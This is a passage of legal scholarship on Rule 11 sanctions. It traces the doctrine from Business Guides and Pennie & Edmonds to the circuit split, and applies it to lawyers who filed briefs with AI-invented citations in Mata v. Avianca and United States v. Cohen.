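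Three days before the hearing, the judge's law clerk called Finley, Kumble to ask what was wrong with each listing. Apparently the firm had never asked its client. It now asked Michael Lambe, the company's director of research, and withdrew three of the ten accusations based on his answer. This made the judge suspicious, so the clerk spent an hour calling the businesses in the listings and learned that nine of the ten listings contained no errors. Unaware of the calls, the firm drafted a statement about the remaining seven for Lambe to sign. On the morning of the hearing, he crossed out one more and swore to the other six, at least five of which were not seeds.

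The company and its lawyers twice told a magistrate that the mistakes were a coincidence before they found the cause. Staff normally planted the errors and recorded them before the directory went to print. This time Burdick had drawn up the list afterwards, by comparing the printed directory with questionnaires that the businesses had filled in and recording a seed wherever the two differed. But some businesses had misspelled names or transposed numbers on the questionnaires, and the company's proofreaders had corrected them. Chromatic's listings matched the directory because both were right. The one false listing was for an invented company. Chromatic said that Business Guides had submitted it to Chromatic's directory, and Business Guides did not deny this.

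Burdick had done some checking, but she had compared one company record with another and assumed that the second was accurate, whereas the clerk asked the businesses themselves. Steven Schwartz made a worse version of Burdick's error in *Mata* when he asked ChatGPT whether the case it had given him was real.

The judge dismissed the lawsuit permanently and ordered Business Guides to pay $13,865.66 to cover Chromatic's legal expenses and out-of-pocket costs. The judge refused Chromatic's request for compensation for damage to its business. Finley, Kumble had meanwhile dissolved, and Chromatic withdrew its request for sanctions against the firm because bankruptcy law had halted all proceedings against it. An appeals court rejected one of the three grounds for the sanctions, which was based on what the company and its lawyers had told the magistrate in person. The trial judge then reaffirmed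 both the dismissal and the payment.

### Whether an honest client should pay

The magistrate had accepted the company's explanation of the faulty list, so the Supreme Court had to decide whether a client with a lawyer could be sanctioned for carelessness alone. It held, five to four, that the client could. Justice O'Connor relied first on the rule's text, under which the signature of "an attorney or party" certified a reasonable inquiry, with no distinction between the two. She also thought the result was sensible, because the client is often better placed than the lawyer to check the facts. If clients were liable only for bad faith, a hurried lawyer could reasonably trust a careless client, and neither would be sanctioned for the mistake.

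She added that people without lawyers already had to meet the objective test, so it would be odd to go easier on a company that could afford a national law firm. The test could still account for who signed. A court could expect less legal research from a client, for instance, because a client might reasonably know less law than a lawyer.

Justice Kennedy, dissenting, agreed that lawyers should face an objective test but wanted to sanction their clients only for bad faith. He argued that lawyers are officers of the court, and that judges know what careful legal practice looks like but not how a publisher should run its research department. He also worried that people with good claims would be afraid to sue if a judge could later call their preparation unreasonable, whereas honest people have little to fear if courts punish only bad faith. The danger would be greatest with emergency applications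 like this one, which leave little time to prepare. He added that many clients who sign papers they don't have to sign don't know that signing creates a duty, so the threat of a penalty cannot make them more careful.

O'Connor had the stronger argument on these facts. Even someone who knew nothing about directory publishing could see that the ten businesses should have been telephoned, and the company had been bringing copyright cases since 1948. Kennedy's concerns are more persuasive when applied to an ordinary person who signs whatever their lawyer gives them.

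In 1993 the drafters moved part of the way towards Kennedy's position. O'Connor had written that Business Guides could escape sanctions only if "attorney or party" meant "attorney or unrepresented party", which she called an unnatural reading. The 1993 text, as printed in the U.S. Code (1999), uses exactly those words, so a client with a lawyer no longer certifies a paper by signing it. A judge can still sanction a client who is responsible for a violation. The rule bans making clients pay for bad legal arguments, which fits what clients can check. They can often verify their own facts, but they hire lawyers because they cannot judge the law.

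### When trusting someone else was reasonable

*Pavelic* sounds as if a lawyer may never rely on anybody, but the Advisory Committee had said otherwise in its 1983 note, which the U.S. Code reprints. What counts as a reasonable inquiry, it wrote, may depend on factors such as these:

- how much time the signer had to investigate
- whether the signer had to rely on a client for the facts
- whether the paper rested on a plausible view of the law
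- whether the signer depended on "forwarding counsel or another member of the bar"

Forwarding counsel is a lawyer who passes a case on to another lawyer. The note and *Pavelic* are compatible if a signer may use other people's work as evidence but must judge whether that evidence is good enough. The lawyer in *Freeman v. Kirby* sued based on memoranda without finding out who had written them, and so had no basis for judging them.

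In *Business Guides*, the magistrate did not blame Finley, Kumble for the original application, because the matter seemed urgent and the information came from an experienced corporate client. He did blame the firm for relying on the same kind of assurance after Lambe discovered, in only a few minutes, that three of the ten seeds were bad. The firm then had a reason to doubt the client and could not reasonably take Lambe's word for the other seven.

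Courts have given less latitude to local counsel, who appear alongside an out-of-town lawyer, often because the court requires it. Some do little more than sign what the other lawyer sends them. Richmond finds no exception for them in Rule 11. Refusing to sign may not protect them either. According to NC Bar Blog's *The Myth of "Local Counsel"*, the federal court for the Middle District of North Carolina holds a local lawyer responsible for the conduct of the case under the court's own rules.

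The same goes for a lawyer who signs for an absent colleague. The colleague who wrote the paper remains responsible for it, and the lawyer who signed can't excuse herself by saying that she only provided a signature. But sanctions are no longer compulsory, and Richmond thinks there is a good argument for sparing someone who signed only as a favour and had no reason to suspect a problem. Lawyers who signed a colleague's AI-assisted brief now make a similar argument to judges.

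### Applying the factors to an AI tool

Lack of time is a weak excuse for an invented citation, because looking up a case takes minutes and the tool has already saved the lawyer hours of research. Lack of time might excuse missing a subtler error just before a hearing.

Lawyers have to rely on clients because clients know things that nobody else does. Calloway knew whether he had signed the documents, and LeFlore had not been there. By contrast, anything true in an AI research tool's account of a decision is also in the decision, where the lawyer can read it. Relying on AI is more like relying on a client when a lawyer uses it to search a company's hundred thousand emails before a deadline. No one could read them all, so the lawyer has to depend on the tool to some extent, but can still open the emails it cites.

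The plausibility of a paper's view of the law does not depend on who thought of it. A lawyer can make an argument that ChatGPT suggested if the lawyer has read the decisions and confirmed that they support it.

An AI tool cannot be "another member of the bar". A forwarding lawyer owes duties to the court and can lose the right to practise, so the lawyer who receives the case has some reason to believe that someone with something at stake has checked it. If that belief is wrong, the court can discipline the forwarding lawyer. An AI system has no licence, owes the court no duties and certifies nothing. If a judge excused lawyers for trusting it, nobody in the case would answer for the error, and O'Connor had refused to allow that result when clients were careless.

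An AI tool's lack of a licence does not by itself decide whether relying on it is reasonable, because lawyers have always relied on people and things without one. They read decisions on Westlaw without checking them against the originals at the courthouse, and they give research to paralegals. They trust the database because it reproduces existing text and has a long record of doing so accurately. They trust a paralegal whose work they know, and the firm answers for that paralegal as an employee. The firm also answers for an AI tool's errors if one of its lawyers files them.

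The committee's list of factors is open-ended, so a judge could consider how accurate a tool is. Good evidence that the tool rarely makes mistakes on a particular task would be a reason to check less of its output, for example by sampling the emails it marked as irrelevant instead of reading them all, but a poor reason to skip looking up the cases in a brief, which takes little time. A lawyer who finds that one of the tool's citations is fake has to check the rest, just as Finley, Kumble had to check the remaining seeds after Lambe withdrew the first three.

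## The 1993 rule and the return of bad faith in Pennie &amp; Edmonds

The amended rule took effect on 1 December 1993, and its drafters meant to keep the objective test. But Judge Newman (2003), writing for the Second Circuit in *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP*, held that a sincere lawyer could escape a sanction if the trial judge had raised the matter and the lawyer had no chance to correct the paper. He relied heavily on one sentence in the committee's note.

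### What the drafters kept and what they changed

The Advisory Committee asked for written comments on the 1983 rule in July 1990 and held a public hearing the following February. The Supreme Court approved the revision in 1993, after what *Supreme Court Review* (1993) called four years of contentious debate.

The committee kept almost all of the duty to investigate. It wrote that the new clause on legal arguments set an objective standard and ruled out the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse for plainly frivolous ones. It also made the duty last longer. Under the 1983 rule, the Fifth Circuit had compared the certification to a snapshot taken at signing. *Revised Rule 11* (Powell and Saucer, 1995) explains that the court refused to make lawyers re-examine a paper they had already signed. The 1993 rule ended that protection by also covering "later advocating" a paper.

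The committee relaxed the duty in one respect. Lawyers no longer had to certify that every factual claim was already "well grounded in fact", as long as they identified the claims that still needed evidence.

The larger changes concerned what happened after a violation.

| | 1983 rule | 1993 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test of the lawyer's inquiry | Objective | Objective |
| Judge's choice after finding a violation | Must sanction | May sanction |
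| Effect of withdrawing the paper | No protection | Prevents a motion by the opponent if done within 21 days; no protection from the judge |
| Size of the sanction | Whatever is "appropriate" | No more than deterrence needs |
| Opponent's legal fees | Available in any case, and the usual sanction | Available only on a motion, and only if deterrence calls for it |

Some judges had already moved in this direction. In the snapshot case, *Thomas v. Capital Security Services* (1988), the Fifth Circuit told trial judges to choose the mildest penalty that would work, and suggested that "a warm friendly discussion on the record" might sometimes be enough.

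The committee had two reasons for the safe harbor. The first was that under the 1983 rule, a lawyer who dropped a doubtful claim seemed to be confessing to a violation. The second was the volume of motions. When a senator asked Judge Sam Pointer, the committee's chairman, what problems had prompted the changes, he answered, "Too many rule 11 motions." He also accepted that the prospect of recovering legal fees had encouraged many of them.

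Judges enforced the safe harbor strictly from the start. Powell and Saucer list more than a dozen decisions from 1994 alone in which judges refused sanctions because the party seeking them had not followed the procedure.

The waiting period also works as a deadline. Once a judge has ruled on a brief, its author can no longer withdraw it, so appeals courts have thrown out sanctions motions served after the ruling. If nobody notices an invented case until the judge is writing the decision, the opponent may be too late, and only the judge can act under Rule 11.

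Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented when the Supreme Court sent the amendment to Congress. He thought it would leave the rule toothless, because a judge could find a violation without imposing a sanction and the victim would seldom recover the cost of responding. Worst of all, in his view, a lawyer could file a reckless paper knowing that he could withdraw it without penalty if anyone objected. Scalia also noted that most trial judges had told the Federal Judicial Center they wanted to keep the 1983 rule.

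The best early evidence on his prediction comes from *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, by Shapard, Cort and colleagues. They surveyed federal judges and trial lawyers in 1995, when Congress was considering a bill to reverse most of the changes. About 68% of the judges thought groundless litigation was as much of a problem as it had been before the amendment, while 14% thought it had become less of a problem and 9% thought it had become more of one. About 70% of the judges supported the safe harbor, as did 80% of the lawyers who mainly represented plaintiffs and 61% of those who mainly represented defendants. Only 22% of the judges wanted sanctions to be compulsory again.

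Just over half of the judges called the new version of the rule "just right", but 32% wanted it to deter more groundless filings even if that also deterred some sound ones, and only 7% wanted the opposite. Two-thirds thought that sanctions should compensate the victim as well as deter. The judges had not seen the flood of reckless filings that Scalia feared, but these were impressions after about eighteen months, so they can't show that he was wrong about the long run. The survey also did not cover whether a judge acting on their own initiative should have to find bad faith, a question that later divided the appeals courts.

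### One sentence in the committee's note

The safe harbor protects lawyers only from their opponents. Several groups asked the committee to extend it to proceedings that judges start themselves, but the committee refused. It explained in its note that orders to show cause would "ordinarily be issued only in situations that are akin to a contempt of court", which is the offense of defying a court or obstructing its work.

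The sentence can be read as a forecast that judges, who are busy and have no fees to win, will raise Rule 11 only when something has gone badly wrong. Lawyers then wouldn't need a grace period to protect them from trivial complaints. The sentence can also be read as a requirement that a judge who acts without a motion punish only conduct as blameworthy as contempt. The committee didn't say which it meant, and it put nothing about contempt in the rule itself.

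Pointer's testimony to the Senate fits the forecast better. He said that a judge could properly invoke Rule 11 against someone who made "broad, unsubstantiated allegations without any investigation". The fault he described was a failure to check, which a sincere person could also commit.

### The affidavit about the pasta sauce

*Pennie & Edmonds* began as a trademark dispute over pasta sauce, in which it mattered who had first used a certain kind of label. The defendants produced a label and a printer's invoice, both supposedly from 1993. The label had a bar code that did not exist until at least 1998, and the phone number on the invoice had an area code that did not exist in 1993. The defendants stopped relying on both documents, their lawyers withdrew, and the law firm Pennie & Edmonds took over.

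Two of the firm's partners asked Frank Brija, one of the defendants, to explain. He said that he had submitted a 1999 label by mistake and that a similar one had been in use in 1993. He also said the printer had lost the original invoice and reconstructed it from memory without telling him. He showed the partners a statement to that effect, apparently signed by the printer.

Evidence soon cast doubt on Brija's account. The 1999 label bore a registration symbol for a trademark that was not registered until several years after 1993. The printer's lawyer then told the firm that the printer, if called to testify, would deny doing any business with the defendants in the relevant period. The partners went back to Brija, who insisted that he was telling the truth, and the firm filed his sworn statement repeating the story.

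Judge John Martin decided the trademark case for the plaintiff without a trial and, in the same opinion, ordered the firm to show cause why he should not sanction it. By then it was too late to withdraw the affidavit. Martin accepted that the firm's lawyers had believed their client, but found that no reasonable lawyer would have done so. He imposed no fine, but ordered the firm to send his opinion to all its lawyers, with a memorandum promising that nobody would suffer if keeping to high ethical standards lost the firm a client.

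Newman and one colleague cancelled even that. The Second Circuit already required bad faith before a judge could hold lawyers in contempt for something they had done on a client's behalf. Newman reasoned that if the committee expected judges to impose Rule 11 sanctions on their own initiative in situations like contempt, judges should have to find bad faith there too.

He also thought the rule's balance depended on the safe harbor. An objective test might deter lawyers from making legitimate submissions, but a lawyer who receives an opponent's motion has time to reconsider. A lawyer facing sanctions on the judge's own initiative has no such protection, and might hold back evidence he honestly finds plausible for fear that the judge will later call his belief unreasonable. Newman preferred to let the other side attack doubtful evidence through cross-examination. He accepted that a jury might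 occasionally give too much weight to a bad affidavit, because he thought it worse for cautious lawyers to keep many reasonable ones from the jury.

Martin had argued that a court has a greater interest in weeding out abuse than any litigant does, so holding the court to a harder test made no sense. He also noted that the committee wrote "ordinarily", which left room for other cases. Newman answered that rule-makers write "ordinarily" because they are reluctant to write "always". Newman did not deny that Martin's standard would deter some submissions that should be deterred.

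The comparison with contempt is weaker than Newman made it seem. He acknowledged in a footnote that a court can sometimes hold a party in contempt for breaking a clear order without proof that the party meant to disobey. He set those cases aside, saying they arose under different circumstances, but they show that conduct can be "akin to a contempt" without being dishonest.

Newman's holding was also narrower than the rule New York judges now apply. The firm argued that every court-initiated sanction should require bad faith. Newman called that arguable, but ruled only on proceedings that begin after the lawyer has lost the chance to correct the paper. He left open whether bad faith is required when a judge issues the order early enough for the lawyer to correct the paper in response.

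### Judge Underhill's dissent

Judge Underhill, a trial judge who sat on the appeals panel, dissented from Newman's opinion. Rule 11(b) sets out what lawyers must do, including the reasonable inquiry, while Rule 11(c) sets out how sanctions proceedings start and what penalties are available. Underhill first argued that Newman had used a procedural difference in Rule 11(c) to change the duty in Rule 11(b), although nothing in the text linked the two.

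The history also supported Underhill. When the committee abandoned the good-faith test in 1983, it said so in its note and added that it expected more violations. If it had wanted to bring bad faith back ten years later, even for some cases, it would presumably have mentioned it. The paragraph containing the contempt sentence lists the new conditions on judges who act on their own initiative, such as the need to issue an order to show cause, and bad faith is not among them. The paragraph ends by telling judges to take a lawyer's correction into account when deciding "what — if any — sanction to impose". That advice would have little purpose if sincere lawyers had not violated the rule.

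Underhill read the contempt sentence as a forecast based on figures the committee had. In a 1987 survey, 81% of the judges who had imposed sanctions on their own initiative had done so fewer than five times in three years. He also disputed Newman's account of the safe harbor. Pointer had defended it mainly as a way to spare courts unnecessary motions. A court needs no protection from proceedings it starts itself, so on this view lawyers did not deserve a higher standard to make up for the missing safe harbor.

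He warned that the decision would encourage lawyers to investigate less thoroughly, because those who knew less would be harder to punish. He thought that if the majority was worried about unfair sanctions, appeals courts could review them more closely without changing the duty. He also noted that nobody had appeared on appeal to defend the sanction, because Martin had started the proceedings himself.

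Underhill made the better argument about what the rule means. Newman's strongest point is that the committee justified withholding the safe harbor by assuming that judges would act only in serious cases. But a case can be serious because the carelessness was gross or the damage was great, even if no one was dishonest.

The two judges were also arguing about a different part of Rule 11 from the one that invented cases usually break. Brija's affidavit concerned facts, which fall under Rule 11(b)(3). A fake precedent falls under Rule 11(b)(2), which covers legal contentions, and the committee rejected the "empty-head pure-heart" excuse specifically for that clause. Applying *Pennie* to a lawyer who sincerely believed a fake case was real therefore brings the excuse back under the clause where the drafters said they were eliminating it.

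### How the other appeals courts divided

No other federal appeals court has expressly adopted Newman's standard. In a 2026 article, Rodriguez found three approaches to sanctions that a judge initiates.

| Approach | Circuits | Position of a sincere lawyer who never looked up an invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective bad faith | Second (New York, Connecticut, Vermont) | Escapes, unless the judge treats the failure to look as bad faith |
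| "Akin to contempt" | Fourth (including Virginia), Ninth (including California), Eleventh (including Florida) | Uncertain |
| Objective reasonableness | First (including Massachusetts), Third (including Pennsylvania), Fifth (including Louisiana), Sixth (including Ohio), Tenth (including Colorado) | Can be sanctioned |

The support in the last row is uneven. The Sixth Circuit stated the objective test in general terms, and the Tenth affirmed a trial judge who had used it. The First and Third Circuits addressed the question directly.

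In *Young v. City of Providence* (Boudin, 2005), the First Circuit considered sanctions against three lawyers for the mother of Cornel Young, an off-duty police officer. Two fellow officers had shot him dead while he was trying to help them. Before the trial, the judge told the lawyers they could use a disputed diagram in their opening statement only if both sides agreed on a correction to it. They signed a correction drafted by the defense, but later decided the diagram had been right and asked to be released from the agreement. Their memorandum, drafted by a young associate, said the court had informed their client "she had to agree". The judge took this as a false accusation that she had forced them to sign. She removed two of the lawyers from the case and publicly censured one of them, Barry Scheck.

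Boudin rejected a bad-faith requirement. He found it hard to see why a lawyer's duties should depend on who later complained about a breach. He agreed that judges should not use Rule 11 for small mistakes, but thought this justified requiring serious misconduct in every case, whoever raised it. An opponent has far more to gain from a petty complaint than a judge does. He admitted that a judge who starts the proceedings is "both prosecutor and judge" and, like Underhill, offered careful review on appeal as the remedy.

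The lawyers prevailed on that review because Boudin read the whole memorandum and found that it later explained, correctly, that the agreement was a condition of using the diagram. The statement was not false, so he did not have to decide whether anyone had been careless.

The Third Circuit went further in *Wharton v. Superintendent Graterford SCI* (Bibas, 2024). The Philadelphia District Attorney's Office had agreed that a federal court should overturn Robert Wharton's death sentence for two murders. One issue was how well he had adjusted to prison. The office told the court it had "carefully reviewed the facts and law", but it did not mention that Wharton had once tried to escape from a courthouse, which anyone could have learned from his criminal record. It also said it had communicated with the victims' family, but it had contacted one relative, without making its plans clear to him,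 and had not contacted the daughter who survived the attack as a baby.

The trial judge ordered the District Attorney to apologise to the family and to give full explanations when making similar concessions before him in future. Bibas upheld the order. He wrote that Rule 11 "requires only negligence, not bad faith", even when the judge acts on his own initiative, and that a judge may penalise lawyers who did not know a statement was false but should have. A lawyer's intent still affects the choice of penalty, and judges should take extra care when there is no safe harbor. Bibas didn't think its absence had harmed anyone here, because the supervisors had a month and a half between the order and the hearing to correct their statements and did not.

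*Wharton* also shows a limit of Newman's reasoning. Newman trusted cross-examination to deal with doubtful evidence, but in *Wharton* the prosecutors and the prisoner wanted the same result, so neither had a reason to challenge the other. The judge learned of the escape attempt only because he asked the state's Attorney General to investigate.

The courts in the middle group are the hardest to predict, because their judges can apply something close to either of the other two tests. The Fourth Circuit tells judges to use "extra care" and the Ninth reviews their orders with "particular stringency", but neither phrase describes a state of mind. Rodriguez gives an example from each circuit. In 2024, a federal judge in Virginia, in the Fourth Circuit, declined to sanction lawyers over fictitious authorities because nothing suggested that they had meant to mislead him. He found the New York decision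 in *Cohen* instructive. In California, in the Ninth Circuit, the judge in *Flowz Digital* fined a lawyer who said he had acted in good faith.

AI has not yet led the appeals courts to settle their disagreement, but it has given trial judges many more cases in which the disagreement matters. In April 2026 Judge Scott, a federal judge in Philadelphia, applied the negligence test from *Wharton* in *Bunce v. Visual Technology Innovations, Inc.* (Scott, 2026). She had already fined Raja Rajan, a lawyer of almost 40 years' standing, $2,500 for citing made-up cases. He then filed another AI-generated motion that cited at least one more. When his opponent pointed this out, Rajan addressed it briefly in a footnote. When Scott ordered him to explain, he said that he had been rushing to meet a deadline, that the other side had refused to discuss the dispute with him and that he did not normally handle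 litigation.

Scott considered only whether Rajan should have known that his citations were wrong, and he obviously should have. She fined him $5,000 and ordered more training. A judge in New York would have had to decide what he actually believed about the new citations. The earlier fine would have been strong evidence that he knew AI tools invent cases, but knowing that is different from suspecting a particular citation.

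People have also suggested changing the rule's text. For example, *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026), sent to the federal rules committee in May, proposes adding a certification to Rule 11(a).

### Whether the majority's fear applies to an invented case

The fear in *Pennie* was reasonable on the facts of the case. Lawyers cannot observe a client's past, and clients with strange stories are sometimes telling the truth. A lawyer who refuses to file a client's sworn account because a judge might disbelieve it has, in effect, decided the case against the client. *Young* shows that the danger is real. The trial judge there found that three lawyers had broken the rule, and punished two of them, over a statement that the appeals court later found accurate in context.

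An invented case has none of these features. Whether a court issued a particular decision has a definite answer, which a lawyer can usually find within minutes, before filing. A lawyer who fears a sanction will look the case up and can cite it without worry if it exists. The court loses nothing when the lawyer leaves out a fake. Newman was willing to tolerate a few bad affidavits to avoid losing many good ones, but courts don't face that trade-off with invented cases, because the same check removes the fakes and keeps the real cases.

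The lawyer also has little reason to fear a judge's mistake. If a judge can't find a genuine decision because it is old, unpublished or missing from the usual databases, the lawyer can hand over a copy. Scheck had no such simple way to prove what his memorandum meant.

The loss of the safe harbor is a better argument for caution. If an opponent had served a motion, the lawyer could have withdrawn the brief without penalty, and it may seem harsh to punish the same mistake because the judge found it first. But if the brief is still pending, an order to show cause also gives the lawyer time to admit the error and correct it. The committee told judges to take such a correction into account, and they may impose no penalty. Newman left open the question of which test applies while the brief is still pending, so his reasoning does not require a bad-faith test there. The judge in *Cohen*, however,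 took the test to apply whenever a court raises sanctions itself.

If *Pennie* is read that broadly, the objective test will rarely apply to invented citations in New York. A careless lawyer who receives an opponent's motion can withdraw the brief within 21 days, and one questioned by the judge can say they sincerely believed the citations were real. The objective test applies only to a lawyer who receives the opponent's motion and doesn't withdraw the brief in time. By then the lawyer has been told that the case may not exist, so a judge might well find bad faith anyway.

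Newman's concern has more force when the case is real and the dispute is over what it means. Lawyers routinely argue that a precedent reaches further than its author intended, and a judge may mistake a bold reading for a false one. Many filings with invented cases also cite real ones that don't support the point, as Rajan's did. A judge could sensibly apply the ordinary objective test to whether a decision exists and whether a quotation appears in it, but be slower to punish a disputed reading. The First and Third Circuits' approaches allow this, because a reading that a competent lawyer could defend is objectively reasonable.

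## Mata and Cohen: two AI cases under the bad-faith standard

Two federal judges in Manhattan have applied the bad-faith test from *Pennie & Edmonds* to court papers that cited cases invented by AI, and they reached opposite results. Castel fined two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*. Nine months later, Furman (2024) imposed no penalty in *United States of America v. Michael Cohen*. In each case, a lawyer had signed a paper without reading the invented decisions in it. Each case also involved a different lawyer named Schwartz, Steven in *Mata* and David in *Cohen*.

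### Mata: ten weeks from warning to admission

Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on an Avianca flight from El Salvador to New York. The airline asked the court to dismiss his lawsuit because he had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT. He had never used it before and thought it was a kind of search engine.

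He first told ChatGPT to argue his side of the question, and it answered in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings, and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. He never saw a full opinion, only summaries and excerpts.

Steven Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023. LoDuca, who had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years, read the brief only for flow and grammar.

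The first warning came two weeks later, when Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases and listed seven of them. LoDuca forwarded this reply to Steven Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz read it but did not tell LoDuca what it contained, and neither man withdrew the brief.

Castel then looked for the cases himself and could not find several. On 11 and 12 April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions and warned that he would dismiss the lawsuit if LoDuca did not comply. LoDuca got an extra week by claiming to be on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was away.

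On 25 April LoDuca filed an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions. Six were invented. Gunder notes that the lawyers had got the text by asking ChatGPT for it. The invented *Varghese* opinion begins as a widow's claim over a death and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. Another, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as a precedent. In the affidavit, LoDuca said only that he could not find the ninth decision, *Zicherman*.

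On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to show why he should not be sanctioned. Three weeks later, and ten weeks after Avianca's warning, Steven Schwartz admitted that the cases had come from ChatGPT.

### Where Castel found bad faith

Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's reply or his own April orders. Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he could impose them only if he found subjective bad faith, which he had to assess separately for each lawyer.

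The judge found Steven Schwartz's bad faith in the April affidavit, not in the original brief. By the time Schwartz wrote the affidavit, he had read Avianca's reply and understood that the judge could not find the cases either. He had searched for *Varghese* and *Zicherman* without finding them. He testified that he had explained this away by thinking the case might be unpublished or hard to obtain. But the *Varghese* citation placed it in the Federal Reporter, a standard published series, and Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone could look up a reported decision.

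Castel called this conscious avoidance, which counts as knowledge. A sincere belief that the thing was true is still a complete defense, but only if the judge is persuaded that the person held it.

Schwartz changed his story about how he had used ChatGPT. He first swore it had merely supplemented his research, then conceded it had been his research. He also produced screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and implied that its answers had misled him. In a later declaration, he said he had asked only after the May order, when he already strongly suspected the case was fake.

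This finding depended little on what Schwartz knew about AI. Someone who looks up a reported decision by its citation and cannot find it has reason to doubt that it exists, whatever tool produced the citation.

Besides the unread brief and the lie about the vacation, Castel faulted LoDuca for swearing to the April affidavit with no basis. Castel wrote that even a cursory look at it would have revealed that many of the opinions were only excerpts and that *Varghese* made no sense.

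Castel also found that LoDuca had consciously avoided the facts by not reading Avianca's reply when it arrived or after Castel demanded the cases. This is a looser use of conscious avoidance, because Castel did not identify a moment when LoDuca suspected the cases were bogus, and LoDuca testified that the possibility had never crossed his mind. Castel inferred avoidance from how little LoDuca did after two court orders that should have alarmed him.

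The lawyers compared themselves to an associate in an earlier case who had signed a false complaint and escaped a penalty. That associate had relied on the client's signed statement, the firm's partners and the firm's files. Castel rejected the comparison because nothing suggested that the associate had reason to suspect the complaint was false.

Gunder concludes that *Mata* mainly punished the cover-up. That is true of Steven Schwartz but less so of LoDuca, because the judge also found that LoDuca acted in bad faith when he signed the original brief, before there was anything to conceal.

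Castel imposed a single penalty of $5,000, payable to the court, and made both lawyers and their firm liable for it. They also had to write to Mata, enclosing the opinion, the hearing transcript and the April affidavit, and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion, attaching the fake. Castel did not order an apology because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere. He kept the penalty low because the lawyers had clean records, seemed truly embarrassed and had already suffered much publicity.

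Mata lost his lawsuit the same day, because he had sued too late. Rodriguez points out that the appeals court in New York has never settled whether the treaty's time limit can be paused, and that courts in several other countries have allowed exceptions. His lawyers might have been able to make a respectable argument from real authorities.

### Cohen: three cases from Google Bard

Donald Trump's former lawyer Michael Cohen was on supervised release, a period of monitoring after prison, for tax evasion and other crimes. Three requests to end it early had failed. In November 2023 David Schwartz drafted a fourth, and Cohen showed the draft to E. Danya Perry, a lawyer who had represented him in another case. She suggested, among other things, citing a few decisions in which judges had ended supervision early.

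On 25 November Cohen emailed Schwartz three such cases, with summaries. He had found them using Google Bard, a chatbot he believed was "a super-charged search engine". Cohen had been a lawyer but had lost his licence. He said he had no access to Westlaw and trusted Schwartz to check anything he sent.

The emails did not mention Perry, but Schwartz assumed that she had found the cases. He put them in the motion without looking them up because she had a strong reputation as a trial lawyer. Perry did not review the later drafts, according to ABA Journal's *Fake citations in legal brief were generated by Google Bard AI program*.

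The government's lawyers opposed the motion without noticing that the cases did not exist. Perry then joined the case to write a reply and disclosed in a footnote that she could not verify Schwartz's citations. She did not warn him first, so he learned of the problem when Furman ordered him to explain. He admitted that he had not checked, apologised and said he would have withdrawn the citations at once if anyone had told him. Gunder adds that Schwartz gave the court real cases to replace the fake ones.

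### Why "extreme carelessness" was not enough

Furman considered three sources of authority: Rule 11, § 1927 and his inherent power. Rule 11 governs only civil cases, so he applied it by analogy. He held that all three required bad faith here. He described an especially demanding test for inherent power, which required clear and convincing evidence that the lawyer had knowingly misled the court as part of a deliberate scheme.

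He wrote that the citations were "embarrassing and certainly negligent, perhaps even grossly negligent". But under the bad-faith test, even gross negligence is only evidence of bad faith. If it is bad enough, a judge may stop believing that the lawyer was sincere.

Furman did believe David Schwartz. Perry's comments on the draft had given Schwartz an honest reason to think she was the source of the cases. The cases supported an uncontroversial point, that judges sometimes end supervision early, so nothing about the argument looked suspicious. Perry argued that "even a quick read" should have made Schwartz wonder, because the docket number of one case did not fit the sentence it described. Furman was not sure, and replied that at most this would show "extreme carelessness". He also pointed out that the government's lawyers, who presumably gave the motion more than a quick read, had missed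 the problem.

This is hard to reconcile with part of *Mata*. Castel had held that signing without any inquiry was bad faith, and David Schwartz had made no inquiry into these cases. Furman cited *Mata* only to show that courts can sanction lawyers for citing cases that don't exist, and did not discuss Castel's holding. The most likely way to reconcile the two decisions is to look at whom each lawyer trusted. LoDuca knew that his colleague was working in an unfamiliar field with poor research tools, whereas David Schwartz thought that an expert had done the work.

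Even so, he had little basis for thinking the cases came from someone other than Cohen. He said he would have researched them if he had known they came from Cohen, so he understood that some sources needed checking. He could have found out who these cases came from by replying to the email.

Judge Furman's order had named only Cohen's lawyer, so Cohen was not at risk of a sanction. Furman added that he would not have sanctioned Cohen anyway. He found it surprising that Cohen had mistaken Bard for a search engine, given the press coverage of AI tools and Google's warnings that Bard could be wrong. But he accepted that Cohen believed the cases were real, because it would have been irrational for him to knowingly give his own lawyer fake cases that the lawyer, the government or the judge would probably discover.

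### The first filings under an objective test

Neither judge decided what would have happened under the objective test. The last column of the table is an inference from the facts they found, and it excludes everything that happened after the first filing.

| Person | Checking before the first filing | Result under the bad-faith test | Likely result under the objective test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Schwartz | Saw only ChatGPT's excerpts | Bad faith, based on the later affidavit and false statements | Breach |
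| Peter LoDuca | Read the brief for style | Bad faith, starting with the first filing | Breach |
| David Schwartz | None; thought Perry had found the cases | No bad faith | Breach, with some mitigation |
| Michael Cohen | None; trusted his lawyer | No basis for a sanction | No breach, because a client with a lawyer does not certify the paper |

*Mata* is the easier case. In March 2023 a reasonable lawyer might not have known that ChatGPT invented decisions, but he would have known that he had to read a decision before quoting it to a judge. Steven Schwartz quoted opinions he had seen only in fragments, and LoDuca had not read even the fragments. The brief would have breached the rule even if both men had confessed the next morning, although a judge might then have decided a reprimand was enough.

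David Schwartz has a better excuse. Relying on another member of the bar can count in a signer's favour, and he believed he was relying on a very good one. But Perry had not told him that she had found or checked anything, and she was not yet acting in the case. He could have looked up the three citations in a few minutes. Furman's finding that he was "certainly negligent" is nearly enough to show that he would fail the objective test, because that test measures negligence.

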